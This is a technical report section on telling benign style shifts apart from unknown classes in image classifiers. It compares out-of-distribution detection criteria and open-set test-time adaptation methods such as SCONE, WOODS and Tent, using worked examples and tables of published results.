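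## What other criteria tell the two kinds apart, and how reliable are they?

HOOD rejected photographs of dogs even though dogs were probably among its known classes, and the benchmark counted this as a success. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies a stricter test, in which familiar classes count as known in any style. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) describes a similar correction in research on "semantically coherent" detection, where dogs from another collection also count as known if the classifier's training classes include dogs.

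The stricter test can greatly lower a detector's score. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 95 per cent at separating ordinary photographs of the known animals from foxes, but only 60 per cent at separating sketches of those animals from foxes. If half of the pictures of known animals are sketches, its AUROC on the full test is 77.5 per cent.

Most detectors use measures such as the classifier's confidence or the distance from the training pictures, rather than content, on the assumption that pictures of unknown classes will have unusual values. Pictures of known classes in a new style can have unusual values too.

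### Confidence and energy

The simplest criterion is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, on the assumption that it is less sure about unknown classes. UASD, one of the methods compared with HOOD earlier, uses this criterion to filter unlabelled data (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024, *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch*).

The fox in the one-vs-all example shows how the criterion fails. Its scores of −1, −3, −5 and −5 for "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cow" gave "dog" a probability of 85 per cent. Scores of 9, 7, 5 and 5 for a clear photograph of a dog give the same probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

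The energy score also takes the level of the scores into account:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)),

where f_k(x) is the score for class k. The energy is about 0.8 for the fox and −9.2 for the dog, so a threshold between these values separates them. This works if known classes get at least one high score and unknown classes get none. But a sketch of a dog may share so few features with the training photographs that it gets the same four scores as the fox. The classifier would name it correctly, and the energy score would reject it.

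Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Wallin and colleagues studied classifiers meant to assign an unknown species to the right broader group, using iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs with a biological family tree. Higher confidence meant higher accuracy when the classifier chose a known species, but not when it chose a broader group, which is how it marks a species as unknown.

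Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of everything in a branch of the tree. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a fox 40 per cent for "unknown member of the dog family", 35 for "dog" and 20 for "wolf". No single answer is convincing, but together they give the dog family 95 per cent. Training can then use the picture as an example of that family without labelling the fox a dog.

Wallin and colleagues also found that most of the correct labels among these appeared early in training, while the wrong, overly specific ones tended to come later. Their method therefore stops adding pictures to a branch once the initial surge of labels is over. With 20 labelled pictures per known species, it did as well as a network trained with every picture of those species labelled.

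### Distance from the known classes

A detector can instead compare the features that a network computes from each picture. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre:

d(x) = min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

Here z holds the picture's features, μ_k is their average for class k, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. A deviation counts for more if the feature usually varies little. Another measure is the average distance to the k nearest training pictures. Both measures rely on unknown classes lying further from the training data than familiar classes in a new style.

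That assumption can fail if the training photographs all have similar lighting. Suppose the standard deviation within classes is 1 for brightness and 2 for muzzle shape. A dog photographed at night differs from the average dog by 4 units of brightness, so its distance is 16. A fox that differs by 4 units of muzzle shape has a distance of only 4, so any threshold that rejects the fox also rejects the dog.

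*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) compared these criteria on a single network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives each criterion's FPR95 in per cent, where lower is better.

| Criterion | House numbers | Scenes (LSUN) | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 48.5 | 30.8 | 57.4 |
| Energy | 35.6 | 8.3 | 40.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 12.9 | 39.2 | 68.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.9 | 28.1 | 42.7 |

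Energy performed better than confidence on all three collections. Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four criteria on house numbers and the worst on the other two collections, so a developer who tested it only on house numbers would have chosen badly for photographs of places. None of these figures counts rejected benign pictures as errors.

Distance can also help to find benign data. Gabetni and colleagues designed a method, S-PUNA, to detect a change of style itself. It starts with original pictures and an unlabelled pool that mixes originals with restyled ones:

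1. It marks the pool pictures nearest to the originals as "original" and the furthest as "shifted".
2. It scores each remaining picture by its average distance to its nearest "shifted" neighbours minus its average distance to its nearest "original" ones.
3. It adds the pictures with the highest scores to the originals and those with the lowest scores to the shifted set, then repeats the scoring.
4. It stops when a measure of the variety in the shifted set falls, which suggests that originals have begun to slip in.
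5. It trains a small classifier on the two sets.

For slight shifts on ImageNet, S-PUNA had an AUROC of 97.9 per cent, compared with 54.4 for a simpler nearest-neighbour method and 84.5 for the best competing method. Its average AUROC over slight and large shifts fell from 98.2 per cent when shifted pictures made up half of the pool to 91.6 when they made up a twentieth.

Gabetni and colleagues used features from the middle of the network because later layers tend to lose style details. Methods based on the final class scores were among the weakest at detecting a change of style, which is a drawback for this purpose but could be an advantage in a detector that should ignore style. The ImageNet tests included no unknown classes, so they don't show whether S-PUNA can tell a sketch of a dog from a photograph of a fox.

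### Gradients and learned weights

A different approach is to ask whether training on an unlabelled picture would help with the labelled ones. The gradient of a loss gives its rate of change with each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If L is the labelled loss, ℓ(u) the loss on an unlabelled picture u, and s the size of a small training step on u, the labelled loss changes by about

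−s · ∇L · ∇ℓ(u).

The criterion accepts the picture when the product of the two gradients is positive, because the step then lowers the labelled loss, and rejects it when the product is negative.

Suppose a classifier has two adjustable weights for "dog", one on muzzle shape and one on brightness. The labelled photographs push these weights by (0.2, 0.4) because the labelled dogs happened to be in bright light. A fox photographed by day, with the pseudo-label "dog", pushes them by (0.3, 0.2). The dot product of this push with the labelled one is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14, so the criterion accepts the fox. A dog photographed at night, with the correct pseudo-label, pushes them by (0.3, −0.5). The dot product is 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.14, so the criterion rejects the dog.

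Gradient agreement therefore sorts pictures by their immediate effect on the labelled loss, not by their kind. That may suit a developer who cares only about daytime photographs. If the target data include night-time photographs, the criterion discards a picture that would have reduced the classifier's reliance on a false clue.

DS3L, another of HOOD's rivals, learns a weight w(u) for each unlabelled picture. In idealised form, it chooses the weights that minimise

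L(θ(w)), where θ(w) minimises L(θ) + Σ w(u)·ℓ(u, θ).

The second expression gives the network trained with a particular set of weights, and the first evaluates that network by its loss on the labelled data. If all the weights can be zero, one choice is the network trained on labelled data alone, so the best weights can't give a higher labelled loss than that network's.

This guarantee holds only if training solves both problems exactly, which is unrealistic for a large network. It also covers only the loss on the labelled pictures, which may differ from accuracy on new ones, especially when there are few labels. If both steps use the same labelled pictures, the guarantee is weaker still, because the network trained on them alone already has the lowest possible labelled loss and unlabelled pictures can't lower it. A developer can avoid this by setting aside some labelled pictures for choosing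 the weights.

In the comparison with HOOD, DS3L was slightly less accurate than Saito and colleagues report for training on labelled data alone. The two figures come from different studies, but such a shortfall would not contradict the guarantee.

### Agreement between predictions

OpenMatch adds one-vs-all tests to FixMatch and trains them to give the same answers for two altered versions of an unlabelled picture. If p_k and p′_k are the probabilities of a yes from the test for class k on the two versions, this open-set consistency loss is proportional to

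Σ (p_k − p′_k)².

The loss trains each test to give the same answer when a picture is shifted or reflected, on the assumption that a good test would do so. But if the test for dogs gives a fox a 90 per cent chance of being a dog in both versions, the loss is zero and nothing corrects the mistake. Whether the answers are correct depends on what the tests learned from labelled pictures.

Detectors that learn from labelled pictures can fail badly when they have few to learn from. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diversify and Conquer*, tested several methods of open-set semi-supervised learning on 50 known classes from CIFAR-100. With fewer labels, some methods performed worse than an ordinary semi-supervised method that did not try to remove unknown classes. Kong and colleagues attribute this to over-rejection, in which the detector discarded most of the unlabelled data because the network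 was unsure about known and unknown classes alike.

Their own method, DAC, relies on disagreement between classifiers. In a preliminary experiment, they trained several networks from the same starting point with the same labelled pictures but different unlabelled ones. The networks mostly agreed about known classes and often disagreed about unknown ones. To avoid training several networks, DAC attaches several classifiers to one set of features and trains them to differ on unlabelled pictures. Its score for a picture is the average, over pairs of classifiers i and j, of

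exp(−‖p_i − p_j‖),

where ‖p_i − p_j‖ adds up the absolute differences between their class probabilities. If one classifier gives a fox 90 per cent for "dog" and 10 for "cat", and another gives it 20 and 80, the differences add up to 1.4 and the score is about 0.25. If they give a photograph of a dog 80 and 20, and 70 and 30, the score is about 0.82. DAC gives pictures with low scores less weight in training.

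Kong and colleagues reason that training on labelled pictures makes the classifiers agree on known classes. Training on labelled photographs might not make them agree on sketches, so they could disagree about a sketched dog as much as about a fox. They could also agree about a fox if the shared features make it look like a dog.

### Learning from wild data

WOODS trains a detector on the unlabelled pictures that a classifier collects in use. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, assume that these contain a share π of unknown-class pictures and are otherwise ID. The method minimises the share of wild pictures that the detector accepts, with two constraints:

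1. The detector may reject at most a share α of ID pictures.
2. The classifier's error on labelled pictures must stay below a limit τ.

This works without marked examples of unknown classes because the accepted share of wild pictures is

(1 − π)·(accepted share of ID pictures) + π·(accepted share of unknown-class pictures).

Suppose π is 10 per cent and the detector accepts 95 per cent of ID pictures. The first part then contributes 85.5 percentage points, and the detector can lower the total only by rejecting unknown classes. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training this way comes close to training directly on unknown-class pictures. The error term in their result is proportional to 1/π, so the guarantee weakens as unknown classes become rarer. On CIFAR-100, WOODS lowered FPR95 by an average of 48 percentage points compared with a strong method that used only ID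 data, and by 7 points compared with outlier exposure.

The reasoning breaks down when the wild data also include benign pictures. Bai and colleagues describe such a mixture as

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s)·P_ID + π_c·P_benign + π_s·P_malign.

In the main experiments, 40 per cent of the wild pictures were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 per cent were the same kind of photograph with added noise, and 10 per cent showed unknown classes. Rejecting all the noisy pictures lowers the share of wild pictures that WOODS accepts by 50 points, compared with only 10 for rejecting all the unknown classes. Its constraints limit the rejection of ID pictures but not of noisy ones, so its objective strongly favours rejecting both kinds of OOD data.

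### SCONE's margin

SCONE, the method of Bai and colleagues, adds an energy margin to WOODS. The detector rejects a picture if its energy is above zero. Training minimises

the share of wild pictures with E ≤ 0,

provided that at most a share α of ID pictures have E ≥ η, and at most a share τ are misclassified. The margin η is zero in WOODS and negative in SCONE. With η = −10, nearly all ID pictures must have an energy below −10, far from the point of rejection. If noisy dogs have features similar to those of ordinary dogs, their energy falls too.

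In practice, training replaces these yes-or-no counts with smooth losses and penalises the network for breaking the constraints. Bai and colleagues started from a network already trained on CIFAR-10. They used half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures as labelled data and drew the ID part of the wild mixture from the other half.

They prove that the margin can work for a classifier with two classes. Let f be the difference between the two class scores, so that its sign gives the predicted class. If the scores are f/2 and −f/2, an energy below η implies

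|f| > −2η − 2·log 2.

Suppose every benign picture lies within a distance δ of an ID picture of the same class, and f changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Moving from the ID picture to the benign one then changes f by at most L·δ. If every ID picture meets the margin and has the right label, the classifier labels every benign picture correctly and the detector accepts it, provided that

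η < −log 2 − ½·L·δ.

For L = 2 and δ = 1.5, the margin must be below about −2.2. With η = −3, every ID picture has |f| above 4.6. A benign picture within the allowed distance is still classified correctly, with |f| above 1.6.

The proof treats L as fixed, but a network could also meet a stricter margin by multiplying all its scores by ten, which would make L ten times larger and bring no benefit. The proof also applies to any other picture within δ of an ID picture. If a picture of a fox is that close to an ID picture of a dog, its energy must be below zero and the detector accepts it. The margin can therefore separate the two kinds only if unknown classes lie further from the known ones than the new styles do.

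The next table shows the effect of the margin with house numbers as the unknown classes. Bai and colleagues don't report the share of noisy pictures that the detector rejected, so the last column estimates it from the share of all wild pictures flagged, assuming that the detector flags 5 per cent of ID pictures and misses unknown classes at the FPR95 rate. All figures are percentages except the margin.

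| Margin η | Accuracy, noisy | Accuracy, clean | FPR95 | Wild pictures flagged | Noisy pictures flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8 | 94.9 | 2.1 | 58.5 | 93 |
| −2 | 58.5 | 95.0 | 3.2 | 55.5 | 88 |
| −10 | 84.7 | 94.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 13 |
| −20 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 19.0 | 16.2 | 12 |

WOODS scores very well on FPR95 and clean accuracy, but neither measure shows how many noisy pictures of known classes it flags. It accepted only 2 per cent of the house numbers, but it flagged 58.5 per cent of the wild pictures when only 10 per cent showed unknown classes. Most of the other flagged pictures must have been noisy pictures of known classes. With a margin of −10, the detector flagged far fewer noisy pictures, but about half of the pictures it flagged still showed known classes. It also missed five times as many house numbers as WOODS.

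The same noisy pictures harmed the classifier under one training objective and helped it under the other. Bai and colleagues varied the share of noisy pictures in the wild data, keeping unknown classes at 10 per cent.

| Noisy share of wild data | Accuracy on noisy pictures: WOODS | Accuracy on noisy pictures: SCONE | FPR95: WOODS | FPR95: SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
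| 10 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 80.7 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 52.8 | 84.7 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| 90 | 52.8 | 86.2 | 1.8 | 13.7 |

As the share of noisy pictures grew from 0 to 90 per cent, accuracy on such pictures fell by almost 24 points under WOODS and rose by almost 10 under SCONE. Bai and colleagues suggest that a larger share makes the shift more severe, but each noisy picture is just as noisy as before. A simpler explanation is that WOODS pushed more noisy pictures towards rejection, which flattened the class scores the classifier needs to identify them.

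WOODS didn't always reduce accuracy on noisy pictures. With LSUN scenes as the unknown classes, its accuracy on them was 76.9 per cent, slightly above the 75.1 per cent of a network trained only on ordinary photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE again improved accuracy on noisy pictures, from 44.5 to 65.3 per cent, but worsened detection, raising FPR95 from 10.5 to 27.1. On handwritten digits, it improved both accuracy and detection.

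SCONE also did not always beat the simpler criteria at detection. On the LSUN scenes, its FPR95 was worse than that of energy on an ordinary network (10.2 versus 8.3 per cent), though on places it was better (37.6 versus 40.1). SCONE classified noisy pictures more accurately than three methods designed to cope with new styles, but it had trained on unlabelled pictures with the same type of noise as the test pictures, while those methods had trained on no noisy pictures.

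The main tests used unknown classes far from the known ones, such as house numbers with CIFAR-10. These tests don't show how SCONE handles a fox, the case in which the proof gives no protection.

### Is one score enough?

Confidence, energy and distance each reduce a picture to one number. Jaziri and colleagues prove that no single number can separate every pair of OOD distributions. If different pictures share a score, shifting probability between them changes the distribution of pictures but not the distribution of scores. The proof doesn't show that sketches and foxes have identical score distributions. It would also apply to a list of scores if different pictures could share the whole list.

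The DISC method adds noise to a picture at several levels and uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to restore it each time. It then compares the noisy and restored versions by pixel error, structure, texture and several other measures, and combines the results.

Jaziri and colleagues tested whether the scores can be used to tell which of several collections an OOD picture comes from. For CIFAR-10, they used three benign collections (adversarial pictures, mirrored pictures and pictures with blacked-out pixels) and two malign ones (butterflies and handwritten digits). The table gives AUROC for ordinary detection and the accuracy of a small network trained to identify the collection.

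| Scores used | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: naming the collection | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: naming the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.9 | 43.1 | 50.6 | 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 49.6 | 64.0 | 19.0 |
| All the existing scores together | – | 70.8 | – | 33.7 |
| DISC | 82.6 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 62.0 |

On CIFAR-10, combining existing scores worked almost as well as DISC, so using several numbers accounted for much of the gain. On ImageNet, DISC did much better than the combined scores. But DISC needs many passes through a diffusion model for each picture. These accuracies also required labelled examples of each type of shift, and without them DISC's accuracy fell to 51.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 47.8 per cent on ImageNet.

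These accuracies don't measure how well DISC separates benign from malign data, because confusing a mirrored picture with an adversarial one counts as an error even though both are benign. The AUROC figures don't measure this separation either, because they count rejecting mirrored dogs as correct, while the full-spectrum test would count it as a mistake.

The newer methods' error rates are therefore not directly comparable. S-PUNA had an FPR95 of 9.7 per cent for slight shifts on ImageNet, close to SCONE's 10.9 per cent on house numbers. But S-PUNA's rate measures how often it mistakes restyled pictures for originals, while SCONE's measures how often it accepts unknown classes. A detector could score well on both measures and still reject most pictures of familiar objects in a new style, such as sketches of dogs.

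### What unlabelled pictures can't reveal

Class definitions can change while the pictures stay the same. If the developers of the animal classifier redefine "dog" to mean any member of the dog family, the wildlife camera's photograph of a fox, which was malign under the old definition, now shows a familiar class.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) turn this into a proposition in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*. By "semantic concept shift" they mean a change in the labelling rule, not the appearance of unknown classes. Take two situations, H₀ and H₁, with the same distribution of pictures but different labelling rules:

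P₀(X) = P₁(X), P₀(Y | X) ≠ P₁(Y | X).

Any set of unlabelled pictures is equally probable in both situations, so a test that uses only those pictures gives each answer as often in one situation as in the other. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, the test will be wrong half the time on average, however many pictures it uses.

Lamaakal and colleagues contrast this with a change from photographs to sketches, which is often visible in the pictures themselves. Unlabelled data can show that something has changed, as S-PUNA's results confirm, but they can't by themselves determine which label the changed pictures should have.

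SCONE has this limit too. Its proof assumes that each benign picture lies close to an ID picture of the same class, which supplies information about labels that the wild pictures don't contain. Its procedure for choosing the margin relies on a similar assumption. Bai and colleagues look for the margin at which the share of wild pictures that the detector flags suddenly drops. In their experiment, this share fell from 55.5 to 17.3 per cent between margins of −2 and −10, and the pictures that the detector began to accept were mostly noisy pictures of known classes. The drop could look the same if those pictures belonged to an unknown class with similar features.

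Lamaakal and colleagues lift the limit with two kinds of extra information. The system learns what has changed from a written description of the old and new classes, and where the change applies from a few pictures labelled under the new rule. The description alone may not be enough, because "any member of the dog family" doesn't specify which visual features separate a fox from a cat, and a small change in wording can affect many pictures. A few labelled pictures alone show some of the new boundary but not how the classes are related.

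Developers can also use labels to check whether a detector is rejecting benign data. If they label 100 randomly chosen flagged pictures and find that 50 show known classes, the true share among all flagged pictures is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. That is precise enough to detect a problem like the one WOODS had in the noisy mixture, where by the same estimate more than four fifths of the flagged pictures showed known classes.

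## What does each kind do to a classifier that adapts while in use?

Labelling flagged pictures takes time. In test-time adaptation, a classifier instead adjusts itself to unlabelled pictures as they arrive to be classified. It doesn't need the original training pictures either, so the animal classifier could adjust to sketches on a customer's own computer. Adaptation usually helps when all the incoming pictures are benign, but adding unknown classes can make it harmful, depending on the method and the benchmark.

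### One update, step by step

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed a method that many later ones build on. Tent adapts a network with batch normalisation in two steps:

1. It replaces the means and standard deviations stored during training with those of the current batch.
2. It adjusts a scale and a shift for each signal in the normalisation layers to make the predictions more confident. These make up less than 1 per cent of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

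Suppose fog raises the mean of a signal from 0 to 3 for the known animals, with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier normalises the signal with its stored statistics, an average foggy picture gets an extreme value of 3. Using the batch's own statistics instead centres the signal on 0 again. Researchers often test this first step as a separate method.

The second step minimises the entropy of the predictions,

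H = −Σ p_k · log p_k,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose the classifier gives a sketch of a dog 60 per cent for "dog", 30 for "cat" and 10 for "horse". The entropy is 0.90, and it changes with the score z_k for each class at the rate

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k · (log p_k + H).

The derivative of the entropy with respect to each score is −0.23 for "dog", +0.09 for "cat" and +0.14 for "horse", so lowering the entropy means raising the "dog" score and lowering the other two. If a step of size 1 acted directly on the scores, the probabilities would become 67.7 per cent for "dog", 24.5 for "cat" and 7.8 for "horse". Tent changes the scores indirectly, through the scales and shifts, and averages the effect over the batch.

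This calculation doesn't use the true class, so a picture of a fox with the same three probabilities would produce the same update and make the classifier surer that the fox is a dog. Wang and colleagues justify the method by showing that more confident predictions are more often correct on corrupted pictures of known classes.

### Streams with only familiar classes

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They used batches of 200 pictures and started from a fresh copy of the network for each of the 75 conditions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

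| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

At the highest severity, Tent gained 25 points, and the new statistics alone accounted for 23 of them. The gains were largest on noisy pictures and smallest on pictures with weather effects.

Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original network was already right at least 90 per cent of the time. On slightly brightened pictures, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The stored statistics come from the whole training set, so when the style has hardly changed, replacing them with estimates from 200 pictures may make the network less accurate.

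A large change of style can also make the method fail. When Wang and colleagues used a network trained on handwritten digits to classify house numbers, it got 71.3 per cent wrong without adaptation and 79.8 per cent wrong with Tent. Tent makes predictions more confident, which mostly reinforces mistakes when most predictions are wrong.

### Adding unknown classes

Unknown classes interfere with both steps. They distort the batch statistics, as they can in semi-supervised training, but the first step may still help. If half the foggy batch shows foxes, whose signal averages 5, the known animals average −0.7 after normalisation with the batch statistics, compared with 3 with the stored ones. In the second step, the foxes push the shared scales and shifts towards confident predictions of known classes.

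Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, tested both steps on streams in which half of every batch showed unknown classes. They mixed CIFAR-10-C with images of house numbers that had the same corruption. They ran through all 15 corruptions either once or 50 times, without resetting the network. The table gives the error rate on known classes, in percent. The last row adds their own filter, described below.

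| Method | Known only, 1 round | Half unknown, 1 round | Known only, 50 rounds | Half unknown, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| New statistics only | 14.5 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 15.7 |
| Tent | 12.6 | 27.8 | 45.8 | 85.2 |
| Tent with filter | 12.4 | 14.9 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

When half the pictures came from unknown classes, new statistics still helped, but Tent harmed the classifier within one round. After 50 rounds, the classifier was hardly better than guessing among ten classes. Even without unknown classes, Tent eventually more than doubled the error, because mistakes on known classes also accumulated.

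Guha Majumdar and Saha found no such collapse, but their longest stream had only 256 batches. With 10,000 pictures per corruption and 200 known pictures per batch, 50 rounds would take 37,500 batches.

*Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) also used streams in which half the pictures came from unknown classes, and measured how well the adapted network detected them. For ImageNet-C, the unknown pictures came from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside the usual thousand classes. Each cell gives the results without adaptation, with new statistics only, and with Tent, in that order.

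| Known classes | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC for detecting unknown ones |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 81.7 → 84.2 → 79.4 | 77.9 → 80.4 → 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.3 → 57.2 → 54.7 | 60.6 → 72.5 → 65.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 28.2 → 43.6 → 45.8 | 49.6 → 55.9 → 51.3 |

Tent lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but raised it by almost 18 points on ImageNet-C, even though half of each stream was malign. The original network did so badly on ImageNet-C that the benefit of adapting to the corruption could outweigh a lot of harm from the unknown classes. But making predictions more confident worsened detection in all three cases, compared with using new statistics alone.

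The exact damage is uncertain. On CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, Tent was 79.4 per cent accurate in this study but 72.2 per cent in the first round of the study by Lee and colleagues, although the unadapted networks were equally accurate in the two studies.

The damage grew with the proportion of unknown pictures. Gao and colleagues raised it on CIFAR-100-C from one unknown picture for every five known pictures to one for every known picture, and scored each method on both naming known classes and rejecting unknown ones. Tent's combined score fell from 47.7 to 42.2, while the score for new statistics alone fell from 49.9 to 47.1. The unadapted network stayed at about 40.

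### Which unknown classes do the most damage?

In *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the source of the unknown pictures, again with equal numbers of known and unknown ones. They call benign data "weak OOD" and malign data "strong OOD". Every method used the same detector to reject unknown classes, and rejecting a known picture counted as an error. The table gives accuracy on the known classes of CIFAR-10-C.

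| Unknown pictures | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 68.6 | 76.6 | 32.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 60.5 | 76.2 | 55.6 |
| House numbers | 60.9 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| Other objects (Tiny-ImageNet) | 57.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 52.7 | 68.4 | 64.8 |

Tent harmed the classifier when the unfamiliar data were random noise or handwritten digits, the least related sources, and helped with the other three. One possible reason is that a network responds to all noise pictures in much the same way, so they push its parameters in the same direction, while the effects of pictures of many different objects partly cancel out. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

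Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) also found that near-OOD data do not always make Tent harmful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, they treated four fifths of the CIFAR classes as known and the rest as unknown. Accuracy on known classes was 66.8 per cent without adaptation, 72.7 with new statistics and 73.7 with Tent. If the classes contributed equally, only a fifth of the pictures were unknown, so the result may be due to this smaller share as much as to the unknown pictures' resemblance to the known ones.

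### Skipping, weighting or raising entropy

The simplest remedy is to leave suspect pictures out of the second step. EATA skips a picture if its entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, usually 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes, or 0.44 for three classes. It would skip the sketch with an entropy of 0.90, but it would train on a fox that the classifier gives a 95 per cent probability of being a dog. In the first round of Lee and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10-C, adding unknown classes raised EATA's error from 12.4 to 25.5 per cent, almost as high as Tent's.

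Lee and colleagues' filter instead skips a picture if adaptation has lowered the probability of the class that the original network chose. They reason that each picture's update raises confidence in its own prediction, but all the pictures share the same scales and shifts, so the net change follows the majority. Correct predictions tend to produce similar updates, so confidence falls mainly for wrong predictions, including those for unknown classes. After 50 rounds of Tent, this change in confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 89.4 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for confidence itself.

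A picture that the filter skips still passes through the network with its batch, so it still distorts the statistics. Even with the filter, SWR, a method that updates all the parameters, still had an error of 72.6 per cent on CIFAR-10-C after 50 rounds with unknown classes.

Gao and colleagues do more than skip suspect pictures. Their method, UniEnt, compares each picture's features with the known classes and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results. It assigns each picture to the curve that it more probably belongs to, then minimises

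average H over presumed known pictures − λ₁ · average H over presumed unknown ones − λ₂ · H(average prediction).

The second term makes the network less certain about suspected foxes, as outlier exposure does during training. The third discourages the network from putting every picture in one class. A variant, UniEnt+, weights pictures instead of sorting them into two groups. It multiplies each picture's entropy by w − λ₁·(1 − w), where w is the probability that the picture belongs to a known class.

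The harm from treating a benign picture as malign differs between these remedies. The table shows this report's own calculation of the effect of one step of size 1 on the sketch with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, with λ₁ set to 1 and the third term left out.

| Treatment of the sketch | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower its entropy (correctly treated as known) | 67.7 | 24.5 | 7.8 |
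| Skip it | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| Weight it, with w = 0.3 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 11.0 |
| Raise its entropy | 51.7 | 35.8 | 12.5 |

If the classifier skips the sketch, it only loses a chance to learn from it. Raising the entropy of its prediction for the sketch makes it less sure of a correct answer and, because the parameters are shared, less sure of its answers for similar sketches.

In experiments with only benign data, filtering mostly did little harm. When Lee and colleagues applied their filter to Tent on CIFAR-100-C without unknown classes, the error rose by only 0.1 points in the first round. In the benign-only test by Guha Majumdar and Saha, EATA skipped so many pictures that it lost nearly all of Tent's gain over new statistics alone, but that gain was only about 1 point.

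Raising entropy can lower accuracy more. On CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, Gao and colleagues found that training only on pictures presumed known gave Tent an accuracy of 85.0 per cent and an AUROC of 81.8. Also raising the entropy of pictures presumed unknown lowered accuracy to 84.3 but raised AUROC to 92.3, a good exchange for most purposes. On ImageNet-C, with a transformer (a network without batch normalisation), the full method lowered Tent's accuracy from 62.9 to 58.8 per cent and EATA's from 65.4 to 59.4, still above the 56.6 per cent without adaptation. Weighting reduced the drop in accuracy for EATA but not for Tent.

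Hu and colleagues found that the success of adaptation depended on how they sorted known pictures from unknown ones. Their method also lowers entropy for pictures presumed known and raises it for the rest. It sorts them by combining uncertainty with similarity to the known classes, because uncertainty alone is unreliable after a severe change of style. The method reached 84.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Sorting by uncertainty alone reduced accuracy to 78.5 per cent, below the 81.7 per cent achieved without adaptation.

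Even the full method was only 0.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than new statistics alone, a difference that means little because all of Hu and colleagues' experiments used a single random seed. Its main benefit was in detection, where AUROC rose from 80.4 to 96.2 per cent.

Rejecting benign pictures outright lowers accuracy more directly. Without adaptation or a detector, Li and colleagues' network classified 70.6 per cent of the known CIFAR-10-C pictures correctly. With the detector, that fell to 68.6 per cent when the unknown pictures were noise, 60.9 per cent when they were house numbers and 52.7 per cent when they came from CIFAR-100-C. In the last case, the detector rejected almost 18 per cent of the known pictures even though the network would have classified them correctly, and it missed a quarter of the unknown ones.

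### Small batches and sorted streams

Adaptation can fail even without unknown classes if the batches are too small or the pictures arrive in an unlucky order. If a signal has one value per picture and a standard deviation of 1, the mean of a batch of 200 is typically off by 0.07, and the mean of a batch of four by 0.5. The second step becomes unstable too. Wang and colleagues note that optimizing a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to its top class, and they rely on the other pictures in the batch to prevent this.

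With only familiar classes, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent still worked well in batches of 32, averaging 83.8 per cent accuracy on six corruptions, compared with 68.5 without adaptation. Smaller batches are riskier. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) recommends at least 16 to 32 pictures per batch, though its own method still performed reasonably with four. In the half-unknown stream on CIFAR-100-C, Tent's combined score fell from 33.3 with batches of 64 to 1.0 with batches of eight, while the unadapted network scored 39.9. Adding Gao and colleagues' methods to Tent with batches of eight also scored below the unadapted network.

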